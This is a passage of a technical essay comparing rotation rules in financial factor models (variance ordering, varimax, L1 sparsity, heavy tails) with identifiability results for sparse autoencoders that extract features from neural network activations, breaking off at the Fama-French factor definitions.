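Rotating the axes of a factor model leaves its fit unchanged but changes how much variance each factor accounts for, how many loadings are close to zero, and how often a factor takes extreme values. Some researchers use these properties to choose the axes. They argue that if separate forces move banks and mining companies, each force should leave a pattern in the data that a mixture of the forces lacks. Rules based on this idea usually give a single answer, but whether that answer is meaningful depends on the rule's assumption.

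### Ordering by variance

Analysts in finance commonly take the axes from principal component analysis, which imposes two conditions:

FᵀF/T = I and BᵀB = D

Here F is the table of factor values over T periods, I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix with its largest entry first. The two conditions make the factors uncorrelated with unit variance and the columns of loadings perpendicular. Each entry of D is an eigenvalue, equal to the total variance that one factor contributes across all the assets. If the eigenvalues all differ, only one set of axes meets both conditions, apart from the sign of each factor. If two are equal, the analyst can still rotate those two factors freely.

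The example of two banks and two miners has such a tie. The bank and mining factors each contribute a variance of 2, and so do the market and spread factors, so the rule allows either pair. Small changes break the tie in different ways. With a third bank, the eigenvalues are 3 and 2, and the components are the bank and mining factors. With the original four assets and a correlation of 0.1 between the two industries, the eigenvalues are 2.2 and 1.8, and the components are the market and spread factors.

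Adding an asset generally rotates the components, so theorems about large factor models usually establish only that the estimates approach some rotation of the true factors. Gersing (2024), in *Actually, There is No Rotational Indeterminacy in the Approximate Factor Model*, proves that the components themselves converge as the number of assets n grows. The proof assumes that every factor affects enough assets, that the noise is at most weakly correlated across assets, that the average squares and products of the loadings converge, and that the eigenvalues remain distinct in the limit. The estimation error then shrinks in proportion to the larger of 1/√n and 1/√T, where T is the number of periods. Both must be large because averaging out the noise takes many assets and estimating the components takes many periods.

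The theorem proves less than the paper's title suggests. Gersing accepts that the data determine the "true" factors only up to an invertible mixture. The theorem instead identifies the strongest direction in the factor space (the first component), then the strongest direction perpendicular to it, and so on. These directions are unique, but they depend on which assets make up the market. Suppose the bank and mining factors have a correlation of 0.5. In a large market with equal numbers of banks and miners, both kinds of stock respond equally to the first component. If 80 percent of the stocks are banks, a bank responds 1.65 times as strongly as a miner, although every company behaves as before. The first component is a useful summary of where the risk in a given market lies, but the theorem does not imply that it corresponds to a single economic cause.

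### Sparse loadings

Thurstone looked for a different pattern, which he called simple structure, in which most variables depend on only a few factors. The table of loadings is then sparse, meaning that many entries are zero. (This differs from sparse codes in an SAE and from an SDF built from few factors.) The idea suits economics because many shocks affect only one industry or region. In *Identification Through Sparsity in Factor Models*, Freyaldenhoven (2020) calls the factors behind such shocks local. He also points out that economists have long interpreted individual factors without justification. Two influential studies, one by James Stock and Mark Watson and the other by Sydney Ludvigson and Serena Ng, warn that rotation makes detailed interpretation inappropriate, then describe what each factor represents.

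The argument for sparsity is that mixing two sparse columns of loadings usually gives a column with fewer zeros. An analyst cannot simply count zeros, since estimation error turns every zero into a small number, and searching over rotations for the most zeros is too slow with many factors. Rotation rules therefore use a substitute. The best known is varimax, which Henry Kaiser proposed in 1958. It chooses the orthogonal rotation that maximises

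V = Σⱼ [ (1/n) Σᵢ bᵢⱼ⁴ − ( (1/n) Σᵢ bᵢⱼ² )² ]

where bᵢⱼ is the loading of asset i on factor j. The expression in square brackets is the variance of the squared loadings in one column. It is high when a column has some large loadings and many near zero. Freyaldenhoven instead minimises the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute loadings Σ|bᵢⱼ|, holding the length of each column fixed.

| | Bank and mining axes | Market and spread axes |
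|---|---|---|
| Loadings equal to zero | 4 | 0 |
| Sum of squared loadings | 4 | 4 |
| L1 norm | 4 | 5.66 |
| Varimax criterion V | 0.5 | 0 |

Both rules favour the bank and mining axes. The L1 norm at an angle θ from those axes is 4(|cos θ| + |sin θ|). A turn of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, reduces each loading of 1 to 0.995 and changes each zero to about 0.1 in absolute value, so the norm rises from 4 to 4.38. For small turns, the increase at the zeros is larger than the reduction in the large loadings because the increase is proportional to the angle and the reduction is proportional to its square.

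Freyaldenhoven turns this comparison into a general proof. The true loadings of a local factor are a local minimum of the L1 norm, provided that enough assets respond to the other factors but not to this one. The factors may be correlated, the small loadings need not be exactly zero, and the analyst can start from estimated principal components. In a simulation with 207 variables and two factors, each affecting 120 of them, the cosine similarity between true and estimated loadings was about 0.78 for principal components and 0.99 after the L1 rotation. (A value of 1 means that the two point in the same direction.)

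The L1 rule can fail even when the loadings contain many zeros. Liu, Wallin and colleagues (2022), in *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using L^p Losses and Related Inference Problems*, give an example with seven variables and two uncorrelated factors:

| Variable | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.18 |
| Factor 2 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.15 | 1.29 | 0.11 |

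Subtracting a small multiple t of the second row from the first turns the first row's two zeros into loadings whose absolute values total 1.31t. But it also reduces the loadings of variables 5, 6 and 7 by a total of 1.55t, mostly through variable 6, which has large loadings on both factors. The L1 norm therefore falls, and the rule moves the axes away from the true ones.

Their remedy is to minimise Σ|bᵢⱼ|^p with p below 1. For p = 0.5, the penalty on a loading has infinite slope at zero, and in this example the true loadings have the lowest total. Using p below 1 makes the optimisation harder. Liu and colleagues found that the choice of p made little difference in most of their simulations and real data, so they recommend starting with p = 1. They also prove that if each variable loads on at most one factor, every p up to 1 uniquely recovers the true loadings, apart from order and sign.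 *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* (Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar result without assuming linearity, in work on climate data. If each measurement depends on a single hidden variable, the data determine the hidden variables up to order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each.

### Heavy tails and the Gaussian obstacle

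Another set of rules uses the factor values instead of the loadings. Independent component analysis assumes that the factors are independent, not just uncorrelated, and that they don't follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. It then looks for the axes along which the data are least Gaussian.

One measure of this is kurtosis, the average fourth power of a variable, measured from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. A Gaussian variable has a kurtosis of 3, and variables with more frequent extreme values usually have a higher one. If two independent factors have unit variance and kurtosis κ, the mixture cos θ · f₁ + sin θ · f₂ has kurtosis

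3 + (κ − 3)(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

With κ = 9, the kurtosis is 9 along the original axes and 6 after a 45-degree rotation, so an analyst can find the original axes by maximising it. With κ = 3, the value for Gaussian factors, the kurtosis is 3 at every angle. No other statistic can identify the axes of Gaussian factors either, because their joint distribution stays the same under rotation. A theorem of the physicist James Clerk Maxwell shows that only Gaussian factors have this symmetry.

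When the daily values of two factors are plotted against each other, independent Gaussian factors of equal variance give a round cloud. If the factors are also independent but heavy-tailed, an extreme day usually involves only one of them, so the extreme points lie in streaks along the axes. Rohe and Zeng found such streaks in a table recording which of 102,660 words appeared in each of 300,000 *New York Times* articles. The streaks were not aligned with the principal components, and varimax lined them up with the axes.

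Rohe and Zeng argue that varimax works because the factors are heavy-tailed. If the columns are perpendicular and of equal length, as principal components are after scaling, the second term of the varimax criterion V is constant, so maximising V maximises the sum of fourth powers and therefore the kurtosis. Rohe and Zeng prove that varimax recovers independent factors with kurtosis above 3, apart from order and sign. They also show that any variable equal to zero more than five-sixths of the time has kurtosis above 3. Thurstone's followers, who looked for many near-zero values, were therefore checking the condition varimax needs without knowing it. A later paper, *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023), keeps the assumption of independent, heavy-tailed factors but finds the axes one at a time.

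The same picture applies to loadings, with each asset as a point. If the loadings form a round cloud, neither varimax nor the L1 rule can find axes in it. If the loadings are sparse, the L1 rule can work even when the factors are Gaussian, as they were in Freyaldenhoven's simulation described above. This doesn't contradict Anderson and Rubin's theorem, because the choice of rotation comes from the added assumption of sparsity, not from the fit. That assumption is partly testable, because if every factor affects every asset, no rotation has many zero loadings unless the loadings on different factors are proportional across a large group of assets. Finding a sparse rotation is therefore evidence that local factors exist.

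Using heavy tails to fix the axes also requires enough data. Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, study the simplest case, in which an analyst observes k rotated factors without noise. The number of observations has to grow roughly as k². Factors close to Gaussian may require more, because one term in their sufficient condition is proportional to 1/(κ − 3)², where κ is the kurtosis. That term is 100 times as large at κ = 3.1 as at κ = 4, although Han and Zhang leave open whether so many observations are necessary.

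For financial data, independence is the more doubtful assumption, because turmoil tends to make many factors volatile at once. Suppose two factors are independent and Gaussian on any given day, and both have a standard deviation of 1 on 90 percent of days and 3 on the other 10 percent. Each factor has a kurtosis of 8.3, but so does every linear combination of the two. Their scatter plot is round on both calm and turbulent days, so it is round overall. Varimax therefore cannot find the factors' axes, even though the factors are uncorrelated and heavy-tailed.

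### Confidence intervals after rotation

Rotated loadings that are roughly right may still be unsuitable for statistical tests. *Beyond Vintage Rotation* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that varimax and many other smooth rules can give slightly wrong axes even with unlimited data. Smooth rules are flat at zero, so moving a zero loading slightly barely changes their value. The larger loadings then determine the best rotation, which may be turned slightly away from the true axes.

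Adding a conglomerate to the four-asset example, with loadings of 0.8 on the bank factor and 0.6 on the mining factor, moves the maximum of the varimax criterion 1.8 degrees away from the true axes. The loadings that should be zero become 0.032 in absolute value, and more data will not remove this error. With 4,000 days of returns, an analyst who could observe the factors directly would estimate each loading with a standard error of about 0.016. If the rotated estimates were equally precise, a test at the 5 percent level would wrongly reject a true zero about half the time. The L1 norm, which has a sharp corner at zero, still has its minimum exactly on the true axes in this example.

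Rohe and Zeng showed that, under their assumptions, the bias of varimax disappears as the number of variables grows. Cui and colleagues reply that it can disappear more slowly than the sampling error, which matters for a confidence interval but not for a rough estimate. They also argue that analysts cannot subtract the bias, because it depends on the true loadings in a way that they cannot determine from the data. Cape (2024), in *On varimax asymptotics in network models and spectral methods for dimensionality reduction*, proved that varimax estimates have approximately normal errors in large samples, which is the usual basis for tests. But that result is for networks in which every node belongs to exactly one group, like a market in which every company belongs to exactly one industry.

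Folomin, the method Cui and colleagues propose, replaces the absolute value with a function that has a sharp corner at zero and becomes flat for large loadings, so large loadings have no influence on small turns of the axes. In large samples, the estimates are as precise as if the analyst had observed the factors, even if the factors are correlated. The main condition is that each factor must have more variables that load on it alone than there are mixed variables pointing in any one direction. The example satisfies this condition because it has two banks and two miners but only one conglomerate. The guarantee also applies only near the true axes, so the method needs a good starting point, and the paper supplies a procedure for finding one.

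### The market factor

Stock returns are a difficult case for sparsity because a market factor affects nearly every stock. Suppose two banks each return m + b and two miners each return m + g, plus noise, where m is a market factor, b and g are industry factors, and all three are uncorrelated with unit variance. The market's column of loadings, (1, 1, 1, 1), is the sum of the two industry columns, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), so the returns have only two factors.

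An L1 rotation that allows correlated factors gives a bank factor, m + b, and a mining factor, m + g, with a correlation of 0.5 and no market factor. Principal component analysis of the same returns gives a market factor and a spread. Each method gives a unique answer, but the two answers differ, and neither has the original m, b or g as a factor.

Freyaldenhoven found a similar pattern in real data, using daily returns from 2011 to 2015 on 272 large stocks listed in Germany, Britain, the United States, France and Israel. The eight principal components each had sizeable loadings on most of the stocks. After the L1 rotation, one factor covered mainly Israeli stocks, two covered American stocks, one covered British stocks, and three covered different combinations of German, French and British stocks. The last factor cut across regions, and the 25 stocks with the largest loadings on it were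 all oil, gas or mining companies. The L1 rotation also produced many more near-zero loadings than varimax. The rule had no information about countries or industries, so the regional and industry factors are good evidence that it finds real groupings. But the two American factors affected nearly the same stocks, so they are identified only as a pair, not as individual axes. None of the eight was a world market factor, though any worldwide movement may appear as correlation between the regional factors.

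In practice, some stocks respond to the market more strongly than others in the same industry. The market column is then no longer a sum of industry columns and remains as a separate factor, but the L1 rule cannot identify its loadings, because they contain no zeros. This also affects the industry factors. Let β be the column of bank loadings and μ the column of market loadings. For any number c,

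βf_b + μf_m = β(f_b − cf_m) + (μ + cβ)f_m

The two sides have the same bank loadings β but different bank factors. With c = 0.5, on a day when the original bank factor rises by 1 and the market factor by 2, the new bank factor does not move. Freyaldenhoven notes that knowing a local factor's loadings generally doesn't identify the factor, and suggests that a further restriction, such as uncorrelated factors, might identify it. Sparsity can therefore show which stocks belong together in an industry, but we still have to choose by convention whether "banks did well" means in absolute terms or relative to the market.

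### Factor values that remain undetermined

Even when the axes are fixed and all the loadings and noise variances are known exactly, the factor values are not fully determined. With p assets and k factors, each day provides only p returns from which to work out k factor values and p noise terms. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) examines this problem, known as factor-score indeterminacy.

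The best estimate of a factor from the returns, f̂, has some squared correlation ρ² with the factor. Now take a random variable s that has nothing to do with the returns, such as a series of suitably scaled random numbers, and form

f′ = f̂ + √(1 − ρ²) · s

If s is normal with unit variance, f′ meets every requirement of a one-factor Gaussian model. It has the right variance and the right relation to every return, and the noise terms can be adjusted to match. Reversing the sign of s gives another valid factor. The correlation between the two factors is 2ρ² − 1, a measure that the psychologist Louis Guttman introduced. When ρ² = 0.5, the two factors are uncorrelated, even though they fit the model equally well.

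For a bank factor on which every bank has a loading of 1 and a noise variance of 1, ρ² depends only on the number of banks:

| Number of banks | ρ² | Lowest correlation between two valid bank factors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Psychologists have argued about this since Edwin Wilson reviewed Spearman's 1927 book on intelligence and pointed out that several different variables could serve as Spearman's general factor. In the 1980s David Bartholomew replied that the hidden value is merely uncertain, and that a probability distribution describes the uncertainty adequately. Michael Maraun argued in 1996 that the real problem is that many different variables satisfy the definition of the factor. Peeters thinks that Bartholomew's answer restates the problem instead of solving it, and that the solution is to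 observe more variables. As their number grows without limit, ρ² approaches 1 and all the valid versions of a factor converge, provided the variables continue to carry information about every factor.

The dispute therefore has little practical importance for a factor that affects hundreds of stocks. It matters more for the local factors that sparsity helps to identify. In this example, if a factor affects only three stocks, adding 500 that don't respond to it leaves ρ² at 0.75. The zero loadings that help fix a factor's axis also reduce the number of returns that carry information about its value.

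## Conditions under which sparsity fixes a network's features

The rules that use sparse loadings to fix the axes rely on zero loadings, which mean that a factor does not affect an asset. In an SAE the zeros are in the codes, and a zero means that a feature is absent from an input. The feature's direction can still have a non-zero entry in every dimension of the layer. Zeros in the codes can be enough to fix every feature's direction, apart from order, sign and scale, even when there are more features than dimensions.

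### Planes that meet along a feature

Suppose a layer with four dimensions stores five features, any four of which have linearly independent directions, and each input contains exactly two features at varying strengths. Inputs with features 1 and 2 lie on the plane through those two directions, and inputs with features 2 and 3 lie on another plane. These planes meet only along the direction of feature 2. Planes with no feature in common, such as the plane of 1 and 2 and the plane of 3 and 4, meet only at the origin. Anyone who knows the planes can therefore find the feature directions from the lines where planes meet.

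The inputs determine the planes because a rival dictionary of five features has only ten pairs that could produce them. Among eleven inputs that contain features 1 and 2, none a multiple of another, at least two must use the same rival pair. Two such inputs determine a plane, so this rival pair spans the same plane as features 1 and 2. The same argument applies to the other pairs, so the two dictionaries have the same planes and therefore the same features.

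Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved the general result for m features of which at most k are active at a time. It requires that no two codes with at most k active features give the same activation, and that every group of k features is active together in enough inputs. Under these conditions, any dictionary of m directions that reconstructs all the inputs exactly, with at most k active features each, has the same directions and codes as the original. Because the result drops an earlier theorem's restriction on the alternative dictionary, any training method that achieves such a reconstruction has found the original features.

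Garfinkle and Hillar's *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) showed that far fewer groups are enough. The groups that contain a given feature must have only that feature in common. In the example, the five pairs 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 and 5–1 are enough, with eleven inputs each (55 in all). The theorem also shows that if the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered directions is at most proportional to it. If an analyst fits six features instead of five in the example, the theorem still guarantees the recovery of at least four of the original five, given somewhat more inputs.

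These conditions are fairly ordinary. Garfinkle and Hillar prove that if the dictionary and the strengths come from continuous probability distributions, and the layer has at least 2k dimensions, enough data determine both with probability one. A layer with 768 dimensions could then have up to 384 features active at once. Garfinkle and Hillar also note that different algorithms trained on different collections of natural photographs return similar wave-like patches, which suggests to them that such features "may, in some sense, be canonical".

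The features must appear in varied groups. If features 1 and 2 appeared only together, the inputs would determine the plane they span but not their two directions within it, and any two non-parallel directions in the plane would reconstruct the inputs equally well. This is the rotation problem confined to one pair of features. An L1 penalty might still be lower for one pair of directions, but only because of how the features' strengths happen to vary.

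The theorem's guarantee also requires an impractical amount of data. The formula that gives 55 inputs in the example gives more than 10¹⁰¹ for a dictionary of 4,096 features with 40 active at a time. That many inputs is sufficient but not necessary, so far fewer may work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The uniqueness theorems also do not show that training will find the right dictionary. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves that it will for a modified SAE whose training adjusts each feature's threshold to control how often the feature is active. The proof assumes that activations are sparse, non-negative mixtures of fixed directions, all of which the method recovers if some further conditions hold. A practical version, tested on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, learned more consistent features than the standard methods it was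 compared with. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the best solution for an ordinary SAE is unique and correct if the true features are extremely sparse, but otherwise the SAE may shrink some features or lose them altogether.

### Sparse codes and sparse loadings

A factor with sparse loadings need not have sparse values. A bank factor can move every day and still have many zero loadings, because mining companies do not respond to it. A shock that hits every stock on a few days a year has no zero loadings, but nearly all its daily values are zero. A market factor moves nearly every stock nearly every day, so neither kind of sparsity identifies it.

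| | Sparse loadings | Sparse codes |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a zero | A factor does not affect an asset | A feature is absent from an input |
| What may have no zeros | The factor's values over time | The feature's direction |
| Evidence that separates two units | Assets that respond to one but not the other | Inputs that contain one but not the other |

Sparse codes resemble the heavy-tailed factors that varimax relies on, but the dictionary theorems do not require the features to be independent. Features can often appear together, provided that the groups they appear in vary enough to isolate each one.

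Sparsity can also single out one code when the dictionary is known. Whether limiting the number of active features is enough to do this depends on the angles between the dictionary's directions.

### Nearly parallel directions

*From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) reviews the conditions for a unique code when the dictionary is known. One condition uses the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If two different codes with k active features gave the same activation, their difference would be a combination of at most 2k directions that sums to zero, which is impossible when the spark exceeds 2k. *Compressed Sensing for Wireless Communications* (2015) also gives the converse, so codes with k active features are guaranteed to be unique if and only if the spark exceeds 2k.

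The directions for French text, legal text and French legal text in the earlier example lie in one plane, so their spark is 3 and only codes with a single active feature are certain to be unique. In n dimensions the spark can be as high as n + 1. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) notes that any code with fewer than (n + 1)/2 active features is unique in that case.

The spark takes no account of noise. Suppose the features "court ruling" and "contract" have directions of unit length that are only 0.1 radians apart, or about 6 degrees. The two directions are linearly independent, so every exact activation in their plane has one code. The activations of quite different codes are nevertheless close together:

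| Strength of "court ruling" | Strength of "contract" | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | (2.000, 0.000) |
| 1 | 1 | (1.995, 0.100) |
| 0 | 2 | (1.990, 0.200) |

Each activation is about 0.1 from the next, so an SAE that reconstructs inputs to within 0.1 could assign any of the three codes to the middle activation. It might be coded as a court ruling in one run, a contract in another and both in a third, with the same dictionary and acceptable errors each time. If the directions were perpendicular, neighbouring activations would be 1.41 apart.

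Mutual coherence, μ, measures the problem by the largest absolute cosine between any two directions, which is 0.995 here. Bruckstein and colleagues prove that a code is the sparsest possible if it has fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active features. This condition is easy to check but very conservative. A dictionary of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions must have a coherence of at least 0.0325, so the guarantee covers at most 15 active features even for the best such dictionary, and SAEs commonly use more.

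The restricted isometry property gives stronger guarantees by considering groups of directions instead of pairs. It requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most S active features, where D is the dictionary and δ is as small as possible. In other words, any S directions must behave almost as if they were perpendicular. In the legal example, the difference between "court ruling" at strength 1 and "contract" at strength 1 has a squared length of 2 as a code but only 0.01 as an activation, so δ is 0.995.

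Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005) proved in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* that when δ is small enough, minimising the L1 norm recovers a sparse code with an error at most proportional to the noise. If δ is 1/5 for groups four times as large as the number of active features, the error is at most about 8.8 times the noise. Random dictionaries very probably satisfy the condition even when the number of active features is close to proportional to the number of dimensions, whereas the coherence rule allows only about the square root of the number of dimensions.

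Nobody can check the property directly for a large dictionary, because there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 features from 4,096. Training also does not draw the directions at random.

### From a stable dictionary to stable codes

Nelson and colleagues adapt this theory to SAEs. For two independently trained SAEs with encoders f and f′ and dictionaries D and D′, their definition of near-identifiability requires a reordering of the features Π, which may also reverse signs, such that

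‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D

for almost every input x. The definition does not set the tolerances ε_z and ε_D. Large enough tolerances would let almost any pair of SAEs pass, so a claim of near-identifiability is only as informative as the bounds that come with it.

Their proof that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes uses four directions in one plane, for example (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, 0.894). The activation (1, 1) has two exact codes, one with strength 1 on each of the first two directions and one with strength 0.745 on each of the last two. Either pair can represent every activation in the plane, so an encoder can use the same pair for all of them.

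The theorem doesn't show how often codes disagree in practice. The dictionary in the formal proof is artificial because all its directions lie in a space with only k dimensions. With 40 active features, all 4,096 directions would have to lie in a 40-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional space. The alternative code may also need negative strengths, which the usual TopK design doesn't allow. For example, the last two directions represent (1, 0) only with strengths of 1.49 and −0.745.

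Nelson and colleagues then prove that dictionaries and codes are both nearly identifiable if two SAEs meet these conditions:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Approximate restricted isometry | The inequality holds for all the features active in any two observed inputs taken together |
| Rich groups | For each feature, two observed groups share that feature and no other; no two features always appear together |
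| Small error | The reconstruction error is below a fixed limit on every input |
| Diverse strengths | Within each observed group, the strengths vary enough to reveal every dimension that the group spans |
| Bounded data | No activation exceeds a fixed length |
| Best-fitting strengths | Given the active features, their strengths minimise the reconstruction error |

The approximate form of restricted isometry relaxes the condition by allowing any angles within groups of features that never occur together in the data. This makes the property possible to estimate from samples, but limits the guarantee to the distribution on which the SAE was trained.

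The proof follows the same route as the example with planes. Low reconstruction error forces the flat patch spanned by each group of active features in one SAE to lie close to some patch in the other. Two patches that share one feature must match two patches that also share one feature, which pairs up the individual directions. If ε is the largest reconstruction error, the distance between matched directions is at most

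(1 + 2/α) × 4√k × ε / (ζ√(1 − δ)), where α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²)

and ζ measures the diversity of the strengths. The theorem bounds the difference between the codes in a similar way. Both bounds shrink to zero with the error ε if everything else stays fixed.

After their paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues formalised the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and found that the theorem's original diversity condition was too weak. The proof needs a varied batch of inputs that share one group of active features in the first SAE and one group in the second, but the original condition guaranteed a shared group only in the first. They now require the strengths in each group to fill a region of positive volume. They checked the matching argument and the bounds in Lean, and used a conventional proof for the step from the new condition to the batch of inputs.

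### Results on synthetic data and on Pythia

Nelson and colleagues changed the standard TopK SAE in three ways to bring it closer to the theory. They allowed negative strengths, keeping the k largest in absolute value. They added a penalty that encourages restricted isometry. They also replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines the code in five steps, because earlier research had found simple encoders poor at sparse coding even with a fixed dictionary.

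They trained each version several times with different seeds, using 4,096 features with 40 active at a time. The synthetic inputs were noiseless mixtures of 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. The real inputs were activations from a 768-dimensional layer of the small language model Pythia-160M. After matching the features of two runs, they measured the overlap of the codes by dividing the number of features active in both runs by the number active in either.

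| Version | Synthetic code overlap | Pythia code overlap | Pythia similarity of matched directions | Pythia squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.813 | 0.166 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.873 | 0.177 |
| Isometry penalty added | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.858 | 0.179 |
| Five-step encoder added (full model) | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.797 | 0.148 |

On synthetic data, the full model gives almost the same code on every run. On Pythia, it reconstructs the activations best but has the lowest overlap of the four. Its overlap of 0.375 means that two runs share about 22 of their 40 active features, compared with about 23 for TopK and 31 for the version that allows only negative strengths. Two groups of 40 chosen at random would share fewer than one feature on average, so even the full model's runs have a good deal of structure in common.

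Overlap counts weak and strong features equally, so it understates how closely runs of the full model agree. The difference between two runs on Pythia, relative to the average length of a code, was 0.297 for the full model, 0.492 for TopK and 0.212 for the version that only allows negative strengths. Runs of the full model therefore seem to disagree mainly about weakly active features.

Results on DINOv2, a vision model, were similar. TopK had an overlap of 0.519, the version with the isometry penalty 0.585, and the full model only 0.356. Stability also had little connection with how well a version found concepts that people had named in advance. On a standard test of this with Pythia, all four versions scored between 0.906 and 0.909.

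### Why the theory and real activations part

The synthetic data fit the theory's assumptions unusually well. They came from a dictionary of exactly the right size, each input had exactly 40 active features, and the strengths could be negative, which puts TopK at a disadvantage. When Nelson and colleagues drew the directions in clusters, so that some were closer together, the full model's overlap fell to 0.873. Real activations may violate many more of the assumptions at once, and nobody knows whether 4,096 directions could represent them even with perfect training.

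The experiments most clearly fail the theorem's condition on reconstruction error. Their inputs had unit length, so with 40 active features the theorem's limit on the error is below 0.007, even if the directions are perpendicular and the strengths are as diverse as possible. The typical error on Pythia was about 0.4 (the square root of the squared errors in the table), so the theorem's guarantee does not apply. It does not apply to the synthetic data either, where the full model's typical error was about 0.03. The model still succeeded on that data, which shows that the conditions are stricter than they need to be, but not by how much.

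Different dictionaries can all have errors as large as 0.4. Each can omit a different part of the activation or describe the same part with a different group of features. The five-step encoder improves the SAE only slightly, leaving it far from the range in which the theorem guarantees that dictionaries agree, and a more flexible encoder may have more ways to reach a similar error.

Nelson and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to optimisation, meaning that training stops at different imperfect solutions. They also allow that the SAEs may be too small. The full model's low error gives the first explanation some support, because it shows that the encoder can produce better codes. But their experiments do not separate the two explanations, and both could be true.

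Nelson and colleagues also computed codes with a search algorithm that adds one feature at a time, to find out whether the encoder or the dictionary was at fault. On synthetic data, using dictionaries from the version that allows only negative strengths, the search gave an overlap of 0.914, compared with 0.487 for the SAE's own encoder. The dictionaries were good, but the encoder was using them poorly. On Pythia, the search gave only 0.398, while the encoder gave 0.631. Nelson and colleagues point out that a search should do at least as well as the encoder if the dictionary is well conditioned throughout. Adding the isometry penalty raised the search's overlap to 0.472 but lowered the encoder's to 0.526.

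Some of the agreement on Pythia may come from the encoders rather than from uniquely determined codes. A one-step encoder applies almost the same simple rule in every run, so two runs may resolve an ambiguous input in the same way. High overlap would then still be real and useful, but it would be weaker evidence that the data determine the code than equally high overlap on synthetic inputs.

### The geometry that each design assumes

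Run-to-run tests compare SAEs of the same design, but the design also affects which features an SAE can learn. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the last step of an encoder as a projection, which replaces a list of provisional feature strengths with the nearest list the design permits. ReLU permits any list without negative numbers, and TopK also requires that at most k entries be positive. The projection determines the shape of the region in which a feature can be active, and a feature can isolate a concept only if that region fits the concept.

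A ReLU feature is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose three concepts lie along a line, with activations near 0, 1 and 3. A ReLU feature with a threshold of 2 can isolate the concept at 3. But any ReLU feature that is active at 1 and inactive at 0 is also active at 3, so none can isolate the middle concept. JumpReLU, a variant that sets strengths below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, has the same limitation. TopK features compete, which gives their active regions more flexible shapes, but the design assumes that concepts differ in angle and need the same number of active features.

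Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters of points, each representing a concept. They scored features by F1, which is 1 when a feature is active on all of a concept's inputs and no others. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but no more than 0.5 for a cluster closer to the origin that no line could separate. Another test used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions each. TopK explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, whereas the other designs could use more features for clusters with more dimensions.

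They also built an SAE called SpaDE, which calculates feature strengths from an input's distances to a set of reference points and lets the number of active features vary. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the two-dimensional test. On DINOv2 activations, some of its features perfectly matched image classes, including French horns and petrol pumps.

These experiments use mutually exclusive concepts, whereas dictionary learning assumes that an activation is the sum of several features. Under the linear representation hypothesis, the activations at 1 and 3 in the example would normally be one feature at two strengths, so ReLU's failure to separate them partly reflects a disagreement about what counts as a concept. SpaDE assumes that concepts are far apart in ordinary distance, and Hindupur and colleagues warn that it can split a concept into overly specialised parts.

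Their argument still implies that a uniqueness theorem can show features to be identifiable only under the assumptions of a particular design. A ReLU SAE and SpaDE could each return the same features on every run, yet one's features could always differ from the other's. Hindupur and colleagues recommend choosing the design to suit the geometry of the network's concepts, but researchers know only parts of that geometry, such as the circular arrangement of the days of the week.

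## The view that something outside the data must fix the units

In the four-asset example, nothing in the returns shows that A and B are banks. An analyst knows this from what the companies do, and that knowledge justifies the names "bank factor" and "mining factor". Variance, sparsity and heavy tails are all properties of the decomposition, and some researchers conclude from cases like this that a unit is the right one only if it matches something the decomposition did not produce. In finance, the usual reference is information about companies. For neural networks, researchers have used the architecture, lists of human concepts, and effects on the network's output.

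### Factors sorted by company characteristics

The best-known factors in finance come from sorting stocks. In 1993 the economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French proposed a model with three factors: the market, size and value. The market factor is the return on US stocks as a whole minus the return on one-month Treasury bills. For the other two, Fama and French divide stocks every June into small (S) and big (B). They also divide them into value (V), neutral (N) and growth (G) by the ratio of a company's book value, taken from its accounts, to its market value. Value stocks have high ratios. The cut-offs are the median size and the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratio among companies on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). The two sorts give six portfolios, and Dartmouth's *Description of Fama/French Factors* gives the formulas for small minus big (SMB) and high minus low (HML):

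SMB = (SV + SN + SG)/3 − (BV + BN + BG)/3

HML = (SV + BV)/2 − (SG + BG)/2

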